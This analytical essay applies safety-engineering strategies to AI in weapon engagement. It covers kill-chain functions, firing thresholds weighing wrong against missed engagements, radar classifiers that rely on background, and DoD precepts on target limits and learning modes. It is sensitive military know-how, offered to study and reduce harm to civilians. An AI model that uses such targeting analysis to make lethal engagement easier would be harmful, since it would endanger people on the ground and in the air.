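# Safety strategies for AI in weapon engagement: safe design, margins, fail-safe mechanisms and procedures

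## Weapon engagement, its hazards and the four safety strategies

Weapon engagement, which armed forces also call the kill chain, is the sequence of actions from detecting a possible target to firing on it and assessing the result. Air-defence systems on ships and on land have used computers for decades to track aircraft and calculate intercepts automatically. Artificial intelligence (AI) expands the role of computers in engagement, chiefly through machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. FedTech's *WEST 2025* (2025), a report from a naval conference in San Diego, says the US Navy wants AI to have an impact in three areas: the kill chain, maintenance, and administration and readiness.

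Safety engineers use four general strategies to keep bridges, boilers and chemical plants from killing people: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. These strategies apply somewhat awkwardly to weapons because a weapon, unlike a bridge, is meant to do harm, and the safety engineer has to confine that harm to what its users intend to attack and may lawfully attack.

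### The engagement, step by step

Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) divided an air and missile defence engagement into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment. They did this in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

Sensing starts when a radar or another sensor detects an object. The system then builds a track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion, and the crew or the software identifies the object as hostile or not. AI can be used here as a classifier that combines data from several sensors and labels the track. It may overlook an object, confuse tracks in a crowded sky, or label a friendly aircraft a threat.

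The engagement decision falls under the function called "Communicate", despite its name. Software estimates where each threat will strike, ranks the threats and proposes a course of action. The crew then weighs the proposal against its standing procedures. AI serves here as a decision aid, meaning software that informs or recommends an engagement that a person decides on. A correct recommendation can still arrive too late to be useful.

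The engage function consists of choosing a launcher, sending the launch command and firing the interceptor. Cruz and colleagues call a setting semi-automatic when AI advises the crew or carries out some operations under set conditions, such as when time is short. In an automatic setting, AI carries out the operations itself, up to releasing the weapon. Because errors at this point lead directly to a hazard, the project called for an optional manual override in future designs.

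Kill assessment is the last step in the sequence. Sensors track the weapon, the software assesses whether it hit, and the engagement starts again if it missed. If the software reports a miss as a kill, the threat keeps flying and is not engaged again.

In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, Johnson, Green and colleagues divide the sequence much more finely, into 28 functions, and examine which AI methods might support each. They note that functions with more decision risk often need a human user. Twenty-one of the 28 functions come before the order to fire, so the officer who gives that order depends on what the software did in those earlier steps.

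With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine starts actions and a person can stop them. If the person does not respond, the shot goes ahead only with a human on the loop. The engagement model of Cruz and colleagues allows either a human in the loop or full automation, which is faster. They stated that air and missile defence in 2021 did not use AI or machine learning, so their analysis concerns systems that were still to come.

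### Wrong and missed engagements

A wrong engagement is firing on a person or object that should not have been attacked, such as a civilian or a friendly aircraft. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Airbus A300 airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Johnson and colleagues cite the case for its time-critical decisions under stress. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the lack of a "friend or foe" signal from the Tornado. Automation contributed to both incidents, although neither weapon relied on machine learning.

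A missed engagement is the failure to fire on a real threat in time. In one scenario from Cruz and colleagues, a destroyer on patrol has met many swarms of small unmanned aircraft, all harmless and probably there for surveillance. When a smaller swarm approaches, the software relies on its earlier data and does not identify it as a threat, and the swarm attacks the ship. An opponent could set up this failure deliberately by sending harmless swarms first.

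Faulty training data can also cause the opposite error, an attack on a swarm with no hostile intent. Cruz and colleagues wrote that this "may not pose an inherent safety concern" except that it could provoke retaliation. Their remark may reflect the fact that small drones carry no crew, but it is too narrow because the same error can kill people aboard other aircraft. When the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner it had mistaken for a hostile aircraft, the deaths were a disaster regardless of any retaliation.

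The existence of two opposed harms deprives the engineer of an easy default. A factory press that stops is generally safe. A ship that holds its fire under missile attack is not. Let $p$ be the probability that a contact is hostile, $W$ the cost of a wrong engagement and $M$ the cost of a missed one. Firing has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$ and holding fire has an expected cost of $pM$, so firing is the less costly choice when

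$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

The threshold is one in ten if a missed engagement would be nine times as bad as a wrong one, and nine in ten if a wrong engagement would be nine times as bad as a missed one. The law of armed conflict and a force's own rules of engagement forbid some shots regardless of the result, so the formula alone cannot authorise firing. It does show that holding fire by default protects people in some tasks and endangers them in others.

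### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

The formula takes $p$ as given, but in practice $p$ is hard to determine. According to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, the data behind a missile defence alarm are usually vague, uncertain and incomplete. A classifier will still return a number for nearly any input, including one unlike anything in its training data.

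*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains that decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, from decisions under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or known too imprecisely, as in a choice between two dinner parties. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could gather in principle but perhaps not in practice.

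Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature, sorted them into the four categories named above, and argued that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of these principles easier to understand. They define safety as reducing both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, applied this definition to AI, but counted an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold.

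They also showed why ordinary machine learning meets only half of the definition. Training looks for a function $h$ that predicts a label $Y$ (hostile, say) from features $X$ (speed, height, radar signature) with the smallest expected loss,

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)],$$

where $L$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The true distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is unknown, so in practice the procedure minimises the average loss over the training examples. Those examples may come from a different distribution than the cases met in service. They may come from the right one and still leave parts of it almost empty, in which case the output there rests on assumptions built into the form of the model. And even the best possible $h$ meets a finite number of real cases, over which the loss can be far higher than $R(h)$. Weapon engagement does badly on every count. Real attacks are rare,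 opponents change their tactics on purpose, and a crew that meets a single hostile swarm gets no benefit from a good average.

Some decision theorists object that probabilities can express all uncertainty, which would make the second half of the definition redundant. Hansson replies that a calculation can hardly account for its own possible errors. He argues that a good engineer with a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat would still fit lifeboats, even if a risk analysis put their cost at more than $1 billion per life saved.

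The reply is persuasive for lifeboats because having them aboard does little harm. In an engagement, the two parts of the definition can conflict. Waiting for another radar sweep reduces uncertainty about a contact but raises the risk of a missed engagement, and the definition gives no rule for how much added risk a given reduction in uncertainty justifies.

### The four strategies

Inherently safe design excludes a hazard from the system instead of controlling it. An airship filled with helium needs no equipment to prevent its gas from igniting, because helium, unlike hydrogen, does not burn.

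A safety reserve is capacity beyond the expected need. An engineer who uses a safety factor of 2 designs a bridge to bear twice the heaviest load it will carry in practice. The safety factor is the ratio of capacity to load, and the safety margin is the difference between them.

Safe fail is the property that a system remains safe when it fails at its intended task. For example, a dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep. Safe fail is harder to achieve for weapons, because a stopped train is safe almost anywhere, while an air-defence battery that stops firing can leave the people it protects open to attack.

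Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as training, approval, audits and warning signs on the fence of an electrical substation.

Engineers can divide safety strategies in other ways. Hansson's own 2006 list treated automatic shutdown and multiple independent barriers as separate principles and left training outside the main four. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) sorts measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural. All these lists begin with removing the hazard.

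### The Naval Postgraduate School study

Between October 2020 and October 2021, a team at the Naval Postgraduate School applied the four safety strategies to engagement decisions. According to *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), the team reviewed literature, attended virtual conferences and workshops, talked with subject experts, wrote complex threat scenarios and searched use cases for possible failures. Bonnie Johnson drew up a taxonomy of risks, causes and remedies. Students carried out four narrower projects on decision risk, trust, data management, and air and missile defence. Cruz and colleagues did the air and missile defence project, which included its own risk analysis. The work was systems analysis and did not include tests of fielded weapons, so the team listed possible failures but not how often they happen.

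The study gives three reasons to expect serious safety problems. One is that AI systems are non-deterministic, complex and adaptive. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, uses "non-deterministic" loosely, to mean that the system generalises from examples to live data and its results vary accordingly. A trained model with fixed parameters can still return the same output every time it receives the same input. Future systems may also keep learning in service, so the system in use would differ somewhat from the one engineers tested.

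Data are another reason, because developers need them to train, evaluate and validate the system, and operators need them to run it. The data must represent the situation in which the system will work and must be protected from bias and corruption.

The remaining reason is human-machine teaming. Operators need an appropriate degree of trust in the system, and the level of automation should depend on how much decision risk is acceptable. Johnson and colleagues reason that people can weigh the options when there is time, but that an effective defence may require a more automated mode when there is very little. This is sensible, but it leaves the machine with the least supervision in fast and crowded engagements, where its data are likely to be poorest.

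The study's poster groups the failure modes into three types. First, the system may make a poor recommendation because its predictions are biased, skewed or uncertain. Second, the people using it may distrust it, trust it too much, ignore it, misunderstand its output or enter errors. Third, an adversary may jam the system, corrupt its results, steal its information or take control of it. Too much trust and too little can each lead to either harm. An operator who trusts the system too much may fire on a false alarm, or fail to act when the display shows a hostile swarm as harmless. Training does not seem to remove the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that system interfaces contribute to automation bias (over-reliance on an automated system) even in users as highly trained as pilots.

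Behind the failure modes stand the root causes, which Johnson and colleagues divide by the stage at which they arise. Those of design, development and testing are mostly faults of data:

- data sets that leave out whole scenarios or unusual cases;
- bias, corruption and wrong labels;
- poor collection, and poor validation, including the lack of any criterion for how much training data is enough;
- a model too simple to fit even its training data, an algorithm unsuited to the problem, or a cost function that rewards the wrong thing.

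In operation the causes are more mixed:

- prediction error, and situations too complex for the system;
- uncertain, erroneous or corrupted live data;
- overfitting, where a model does very well on its training data and poorly on new examples;
- output that operators cannot explain, misplaced trust and operator error;
- hacking, deception and the insertion of false data.

The study applies the four strategies to these hazards in a form close to Varshney and Alemzadeh's. Inherently safe design means using models that their designers can interpret and dropping variables that have no causal effect on the outcome. Safe fail covers manual override and what the study calls metacognition, in which a system monitors itself for signs of failure. Procedural safeguards are audits, training, warnings and continuing evaluation. Safety reserves fit least well, because the study interprets them as validating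 the training data and allowing enough time and resources for training. Both are worth doing, but good data do not provide spare capacity as extra steel in a bridge does.

The study concludes that engineers must examine each strategy for every application and tailor it to the particular military task and setting. This conclusion appears among its recommendations for further research and rests on a good argument rather than a test, since the study did not compare tailored safeguards with general ones. Johnson argues that each application domain has its own range of failure modes, and that software that advises an officer fails in different ways from a machine that acts on the world directly. CNA (2019), a research organisation that advises the US Navy, had similarly distinguished the safety risks of AI technology in general from those of particular military uses, in the form of autonomy and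 decision aids. The two opposed harms are another reason to tailor the strategies. When a ship is defending itself, there are only seconds to act and its own crew is at risk. When software proposes targets for a strike planned days ahead, there is usually time to wait, and the people most at risk from its mistakes are not the ones using it.

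## Removing hazards from the design

Inherently safe design is simple to apply to an airship, because the designer can replace the hazardous gas with another one. In a weapon that uses AI, the hazard is harder to identify. Varshney and Alemzadeh look for it inside the model, in whatever the model has learned that is unrelated to its task. Military safety engineers look for it in the weapon, and limit what the software can do however badly it performs. Either can be done without the other. For example, a drone can have a very narrow task but use a classifier that nobody understands.

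### Readable models and causal features

Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell tanks from trucks in radar images. In the training images, all the tanks stand on grassland and all the trucks stand in a factory yard. Training favours any rule that separates the two classes, and ground texture separates them perfectly. The classifier does very well on test images from the same two places, but when it is given an image of a truck on grassland, it labels the truck a tank.

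Varshney and Alemzadeh propose two remedies. The first is to require an interpretable model, whose decision rule people can read. If the classifier were a short list of weighted features, such as length, width, the presence of a turret and the roughness of the ground, an engineer would notice the weight on the ground and remove that feature. The second is to exclude features that have no causal relation to the outcome. A tank's hull, gun and tracks shape its radar echo, but the grass around it would look the same if a truck were there instead. Engineers can therefore exclude the grass before training, even if nobody has yet found that it causes errors.

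Ordinary training will do neither of these things, because using the grass as a cue lowers the average loss. The engineers have to constrain which models the training procedure may choose. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that this may reduce accuracy, at least on data that resemble the training set, but consider the reduction in epistemic uncertainty worth it.

Many developers would rather keep the opaque network and explain it afterwards. One common tool produces a heat map of the pixels that most affected the output. Another fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single image. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, proposed the two remedies without discussing such tools, but his later paper with Alemzadeh excludes these tools from inherently safe design because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. A heat map may highlight the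 turret and lead an engineer to approve the classifier, but the hazard remains if the network still bases part of its score on the grass.

Explanation tools can still reveal that a classifier depends on the background, which is a good reason to reject it. They cannot rule out such dependence, because an explanation of an opaque model is always an incomplete estimate of it, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*.

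### What radar classifiers learn

The example of the tank on the grass is close to a real case. For more than 25 years, researchers on automatic target recognition have measured their progress on MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles. SAR can image the ground at night and through cloud. Deep networks now identify about 99% of the MSTAR test vehicles correctly. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines how they do it.

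Shaya trained and tested a modern image network on whole images, then on images with a square around the vehicle set to zero, and then on images with everything outside such a square set to zero. He repeated this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Part of that test used scenes absent from the training data. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, each averaged over three training runs.

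| Test images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The network still identified the right MSTAR vehicle almost three-quarters of the time when only a narrow frame of ground was left in the image. The fourth column shows that the vehicle alone is enough to identify it, but a network trained on whole images also uses the ground. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which a classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the ground, nearly as far as when they masked the target (27%). Some of that fall may come from the blanked area itself, because the training images had no such areas.

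The table also shows the trade-off that Varshney and Alemzadeh described for the causal remedy. Leaving out the background lowered accuracy by less than one point on MSTAR and by 3.5 points on the familiar scenes of ATRNet-STAR, but raised it by eight points on the new scenes. On these figures the trade-off is worthwhile, but 30.8% accuracy on new scenes is still far too low for a weapon. The same vehicle-only network reached 94.7% on held-out images from its training scenes, so most of the loss in new scenes remained after the background was removed. Some ground stayed in the images because Shaya's square was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was only 45. A vehicle's appearance in radar may also change with its surroundings, though Shaya did not test this.

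Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, had already measured how much each part of an MSTAR image contributes to recognition. They divided the image into the target, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter, and borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team fairly among its members. For a region $i$ of the set $N$ of regions it is

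$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the network's score for the correct class when only the regions in $S$ keep their original content and faint noise fills the rest. The bracket is the gain from restoring region $i$, and the sum averages this gain over every order in which one could restore the three regions.

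Across eight networks, clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the total. The network that relied most on clutter also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so an engineer choosing by test accuracy would have picked it. In MSTAR, the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differs between classes in the same way in the training and test images. Li and colleagues tried to remove this false cue by rescaling the clutter until the ratio fell in the same narrow range for every class. This reduced dependence on clutter, but the large networks still used its texture.

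That result exposes a practical weakness in the causal remedy. Engineers can remove an unwanted feature from a table by deleting its column, but in an image the feature is a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, and when they suppress one version of it the network can learn another. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes a more general approach, which treats the background as a confounder (a factor that creates a misleading association between image and label) and adds a term to the training objective to counteract it. However, the reported improvement is on MSTAR, where the training and test vehicles all stand on similar grassland, so it doesn't show whether the method would work in a city.

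### How far off inherently safe models are

In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) adopted the four strategies of safety engineering but set aside the first, because they believed the field was "far from reaching" inherently safe AI. They also observed that designers used interpretability techniques mostly to improve their networks and seldom to support safety assessments. In their later survey of some 300 papers, Mohseni and colleagues still called inherently safe design an open problem. They argued that engineers need a readable model, a formal specification of what it should do, and verification that it does so. Full verification is computationally intractable for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

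Engineers can now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a great many images, but this did not reduce reliance on the background in Shaya's test. He used SARATR-X, which its developers had trained on about 180,000 radar images. On whole MSTAR images it matched a network that had started from ordinary photographs, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, against 73.3% for the other network. In new scenes it scored 16.8%. The judgement of 2020 therefore seems to stand, at least for radar images of vehicles, though Shaya tried only one such model with one training recipe. He suggests that training on radar images may teach a network to model terrain particularly well, but he did not test that explanation.

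Mohseni and colleagues note that shallow and linear models of low-dimensional sensor data avoid the verification problem that images create. An air-defence classifier that uses only a track's speed, height and heading might be such a model, and an officer could read its whole rule on a single page. A drone that picks out vehicles with a camera or an imaging radar cannot currently rely on such a simple model. Its designers face what the survey describes as an unavoidable trade-off between interpretability and performance, and if they choose performance, they need safety measures outside the model.

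### Limits on target, area and time

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (DoD, 2021) sets out 36 short precepts for the people who manage, design and operate drones, ground robots and other unmanned systems. The precepts are recommendations, and a programme may depart from one if it documents its engineering reasons and the authority that accepts the risk approves.

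Under design precept 14, autonomous functions should select and engage only targets "predefined by an authorized human". The human may name individual targets or specific groups of targets. An algorithm may recommend a person as a target, but an operator must then make the final decision. The 2012 policy directive on which the precept rests requires senior review for anything beyond that. If the weapon loses contact with its operator, it should not move on to targets that no human has selected, and the operator's existing approvals should expire after a time that suits the mission. Expiry is sensible because a vehicle that was a lawful target when approved may later have wounded people in it.

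DoD also recommends limits on how long an autonomous function may run, where it may run, and how much it may influence the vehicle's movement. When no person can supervise the function, simple verified software should enforce these limits during operation.

Such limits differ in how completely they remove a hazard. DoD suggests hard or soft stops that keep a weapon from pointing into forbidden sectors, so that it does not fire into its own structure or at friendly systems. A hard stop is inherently safe design in the traditional sense, because a gun that cannot turn that far will not fire in that direction whatever the software computes. A boundary on a digital map is weaker because it works only while the weapon can determine its position, and the guide lists denial of satellite navigation among the hazards designers should prepare for. A limit on the type of target is weaker still, because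 the weapon has to recognise the type.

### Learning in the field

A system that keeps learning during operations could acquire a new hazard after engineers have removed the old ones. According to DoD, tests validate a particular decision logic, and any later change to that logic nullifies the validation. If one drone in a fleet keeps learning after deployment, its behaviour may become unique, and test results from other drones of its type would no longer describe it.

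Design precept 13 therefore keeps newly learned behaviour away from safety functions until engineers have validated it. Under operational precept 11, the operator should also be able to disable the learning mode, in which a system changes its own knowledge or decision logic. With learning disabled, the drone may still collect data and work out new decision logic, but it stores the result for later analysis and completes the mission with the logic it had at launch. This reduces capability mainly by delaying adaptation. If the enemy repaints its vehicles, for example, the classifier won't account for the change until somebody has tested and installed an update.

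The delay also helps, because a classifier that does not change at sea cannot learn the wrong lesson from a run of harmless swarms, the way the destroyer's software did in the scenario from Cruz and colleagues. Its developers could still teach the next version that lesson on shore by training it on the same encounters.

The ban is less strict than the precept suggests. Elsewhere in the guide, DoD allows a commander's side to weigh the value of modified behaviour against the risk of non-validated logic, and to leave the learning mode on for all or part of a mission. It expects that any learning related to target engagement would probably stay off while the machine is in training or deployed. That expectation is a weak safeguard for the function that decides what the weapon fires on. As inherently safe design, the measure would be much stronger if the fielded weapon had no learning mode, because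 then nobody could switch it on under pressure.

The guide offers a compromise in which designers first analyse the hazards of each function and then confine learning within defined, deterministic and verifiable boundaries. This could work well for a drone that adjusts its flight to temperature and air density, one of DoD's own examples, because an engineer can state the safe range of a control setting in numbers. It is much less clear what the boundary would be for a learned concept such as "tank".

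### Separating the software

Under DoD's design precept 9, engineers should partition safety-significant software from the rest, both physically and functionally. The partition is meant to protect the safety functions from interference or corrupted data, and to contain autonomous behaviour that is hard to predict. In one DoD example, an unmanned ground vehicle checks its own stability with separate software on a different processor from the one that runs its autonomous navigation. If the navigation software crashes or produces an absurd output, the stability check continues to run. Separation also makes testing easier, because engineers can verify the conventional part by conventional means without understanding the AI.

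Under the guide, AI may support search and identification during an engagement, but it should not control the functions for engaging and firing, or the subsystems that arm and release a weapon. This removes the hazard of an unpredictable program directly setting off a warhead.

Partitioning guards against faults that spread through shared memory and processors, but not against wrong data in the right format. Conventional firing software may release the weapon only when certain conditions hold, for instance that the target is inside the permitted area and belongs to the permitted type. The software relies on the navigation system for the first condition and the classifier for the second. If the classifier labels a bus as a missile launcher, the label passes through the partition as valid data, and the firing software acts on it as designed.

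### Who belongs to the permitted class

Narrowing the list of targets thus runs into the problem that the interpretable model was supposed to solve. A commander can write "tank" on the list but does not decide what the model classifies as a tank. The model learns its classes from the training data, without a formal specification, so what it learned can differ from what its designers meant. Mohseni and colleagues count this among the basic gaps between machine learning and safety standards. In the words of precept 14 a human has predefined the target, but in practice the human has predefined only its name.

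Shaya tested how well a network recognises vehicles that have a gap in their training data. He trained it on images of 40 vehicle types taken with the radar looking down at 15 degrees, added images at 60 degrees for 30 of them, and tested it at 60 degrees. It recognised the other ten types 9.0% of the time. The figure was 22.4% when none of the 40 had images at 60 degrees, so adding these images for most types made recognition worse for the rest. The network labelled 89.5% of the ten types' images as one of the 30 types it had seen at 60 degrees, compared with 75% for random guessing. With a smaller gap, from 30 degrees to 45, the share mislabelled this way was 26.4%.

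The experiment used civilian vehicles, and all ten had appeared in the training data from another angle. If a vehicle type is missing from the training data entirely, the network has no correct label for it and will misidentify it unless it can leave it unclassified.

A short list of permitted targets helps. If only three of the 30 known types were permitted, and the wrong names were spread evenly across all 30, about 9% of the unfamiliar vehicles would be labelled as permitted targets (three thirtieths of 89.5%). In practice, vehicles that resemble a permitted target would be labelled as one much more often, and the crew most needs a correct answer about those vehicles.

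Limits on area and time can be examined in the same way. Let $d$ be the number of civilian vehicles that appear per square kilometre per hour, $A$ the permitted area, $T$ the permitted time, and $q$ the probability that the classifier places a civilian vehicle in the permitted class. If the weapon examines each vehicle once and fires on every one that it places in that class, the expected number of wrong engagements is

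$$dATq.$$

With a rate $d$ of two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, an area $A$ of ten square kilometres, a time $T$ of ten hours and an error rate $q$ of 1%, the expected number of wrong engagements is two. Halving the time reduces it to one. But if real targets appear at a rate $t$ and the classifier recognises them with probability $r$, the expected number of correct engagements is $tATr$, and halving the time halves that as well. The ratio of wrong to correct engagements is $dq/(tr)$, which does not depend on the area or the time, so making the box smaller does not improve it. Placing the box where civilians are few does, but that requires knowledge of the particular place and hour.

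The designer removes the hazard of hitting civilians only if $d$ or $q$ is zero, just as using helium removes the hazard of burning hydrogen. No classifier discussed here comes near $q=0$. A stretch of sea with no civilian traffic might have $d=0$, and a weapon with even a mediocre classifier could not hit a civilian ship there, although it could still hit a friendly one. On a road, the designer can only reduce the risk, and each reduction means more missed engagements. For example, if the enemy mounts rockets on pickup trucks, a weapon whose target list contains only tanks will ignore them, but adding pickup trucks to the list would also make farmers' trucks targets.

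## Safety margins for uncertain predictions

If a weapon will operate on a road that civilians use, its designer has to leave room for error because they cannot remove the hazard of a wrong engagement. Structural engineers have done this with explicit numbers since the nineteenth century. Hansson traces the term "safety factor" to a manual that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Air traffic controllers use a minimum distance between aircraft as a safety margin.

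Structural engineers expect a safety margin to cover heavier loads than they foresaw, worse materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. In principle they could describe loads and materials by probability distributions, but they rarely have enough measurements to estimate the extremes, where failures happen. The other three are mostly errors in the theory or in its use, but a beam with twice the necessary strength helps against them too.

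A classifier has no beam to thicken, so its designers need another definition of spare capacity.

### Limiting the worst case

Varshney and Alemzadeh represent what the designers do not know about the conditions of use by the symbol $\theta$. It may stand for the weather, the camera, the share of contacts that are hostile, or the share of training examples with wrong labels. For a model $h$, $R(h,\theta)$ is the expected loss if condition $\theta$ holds. $R^*(\theta)$ is the expected loss of the best model that the designers could have chosen if they had known $\theta$ in advance. They then look for the $h$ that keeps one of these two quantities small:

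$$\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\theta}\,\bigl[R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\bigr].$$

The operator $\max_\theta$ selects the condition in which the model performs worst relative to the best available model. The ratio is analogous to the safety factor, and the difference to the safety margin. The analogy is loose because a bridge builder wants a large safety factor, while a classifier designer wants a ratio close to 1.

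The two formulas can favour different models, as the results of Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) show. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, they trained one type of network on five sets of thermal images of drones and tested each resulting detector on all five. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding drones without raising false alarms. One minus the score can serve as a rough substitute for $R$, and the lowest such value among the five detectors on a test set can serve as a substitute for $R^*$. The table uses these substitutes to compare a detector trained on CST Anti-UAV, a large set filmed from rotating platforms and from drones, with one trained on LRDDv3, a much smaller set filmed in the air.

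| Test images | Trained on CST | Trained on LRDDv3 | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.253 | 0.574 | 0.253 |
| Hamburg2 | 0.268 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.990 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Worst ratio | 1.70 | 2.27 | |
| Worst difference | 0.408 | 0.321 | |

A designer who limits the worst ratio would choose the detector trained on CST, while one who limits the worst difference would choose the other. The remaining three detectors do worse on both measures. Extra errors raise the ratio most in easy conditions, where the best model makes few errors. In a weapon, each extra error may injure somebody whether conditions are easy or hard, so the difference seems the better guide.

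Neither formula is enough by itself. On the LRDDv3 images, even the best detector had a risk of 0.582, so a model could have a difference of zero and still be useless. Designers therefore also need a ceiling on $R(h,\theta)$ itself. The maximum also covers only the conditions listed in advance, whereas extra steel in a bridge helps it bear unforeseen loads too.

### The threshold for firing

Firing on a contact does less expected harm than holding fire when the probability $p$ that the contact is hostile exceeds $W/(W+M)$, where $W$ is the harm from a wrong engagement and $M$ is the harm from a missed one. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of $W$ to $M$. If the commanders of an air-defence battery beside a civil air route judge a wrong engagement 99 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 0.99. For a ship facing possible anti-ship missiles in waters without civilian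 traffic, a missed engagement might be four times as bad as a wrong one. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.20, so the ship would fire on some objects that were probably harmless.

Both figures apply only if the crew knows $p$. In practice the crew has a score from a model, and the score may be too high. If tests suggest that the score exceeds the true probability by at most 0.05, the crew can allow for this by adding 0.05 to the threshold. This raises the ship's threshold to 0.25 and the battery's to 1.04. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no score justifies automatic fire by the battery. Its software would have to refer every contact to a person with other evidence, such as a radio call to the aircraft.

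A developer who wanted automatic fire might reply that the reserve should be a factor instead. In terms of odds, the rule is to fire when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{W}{M},$$

and a safety factor of 2 doubles the right-hand side. The ship would then need odds of 1 to 2, a score of 0.33, and the battery odds of 198 to 1, a score of about 0.995. This version never exceeds 1, but it works only if somebody has established that the odds behind a score are wrong by no more than a factor of two. Near the top of the scale, that means telling an error rate of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 100, which takes a great many test cases.

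### What the margin costs

Suppose $W=1$, $M=4$, and the ship's software gives a contact a score of 0.24. The ship would fire without the margin but holds fire with it. If the score is right, the expected loss is 0.96 for holding fire and 0.76 for firing, so the margin raises the expected loss by 0.20. If the true probability is only 0.19, the expected loss is 0.76 for holding fire and 0.81 for firing, so the margin reduces it by 0.05. Here the margin lowers the expected loss overall only if there is more than an 80% chance that the score is too high by the full 0.05.

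The expected-cost rule therefore does not supply the margin. A designer who adds it gives extra weight to avoiding wrong engagements, beyond what $W$ already expresses, because the score might be misleading. Someone equally worried about missed engagements could argue that the score might be too low and subtract 0.05, which would lower the ship's threshold to 0.15. Extra steel makes a bridge more expensive, but moving the threshold to reduce one kind of wrong decision increases the other kind, so a single threshold cannot include both margins.

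Lenhard and colleagues found this trade-off between two sizes of one network, tested on the same images with the same score cut-off. The smaller network missed 41.9% of the drones, compared with 53.7% for the larger one, but 36.7% of its detections were false, compared with 3.0%. For every 1,000 drones in the images, the smaller network finds about 118 more and raises about 320 more false alarms, or 2.7 for each additional drone found. If every false alarm led to a wrong engagement and every overlooked drone to a missed one, the smaller network would suit the ship, for which a miss is four times as bad as a wrong engagement, but would be a very poor choice for the battery.

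### Lives and the presumption of civilian status

Any rule for firing arguably implies a trade-off between civilian lives and the ship's safety, even if nobody states it. A crew that fires whenever a contact is 90% likely to be hostile is acting as if a wrong engagement were at most nine times as bad as a missed one. Many people will object that a civilian's life cannot be weighed against a ship, but writing down the ratio at least allows a superior or a court to dispute it.

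The reply explains why the formula is useful but does not make the ratio legitimate, because the two errors harm different people. The crew that sets $M$ would die in a missed engagement, so it has a strong reason to set $M$ high, while the passengers of an airliner have no say in $W$. Hansson holds that probability calculations can "support, but never supplant" an engineer's ethical judgement, which seems right here too.

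The law also limits what the formula may decide. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The treaty does not quantify doubt, but at a threshold of 0.25 a contact may be three times as likely to be harmless as hostile, and it would be hard to deny that doubt remains. Such a low threshold is therefore defensible only where the harmless explanations involve no civilians, for instance when the object is either a missile or a piece of debris. Where the object might be an airliner or a family car, the legal duty takes precedence and the formula can only make the rule stricter.

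### Whether a score is a probability

The threshold and its margin make sense only if the scores are calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in changed conditions, explains that a detector is calibrated when its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. To measure calibration error, testers usually group predictions by score, compare each group's average score with the share of its predictions that were correct, and average the gaps.

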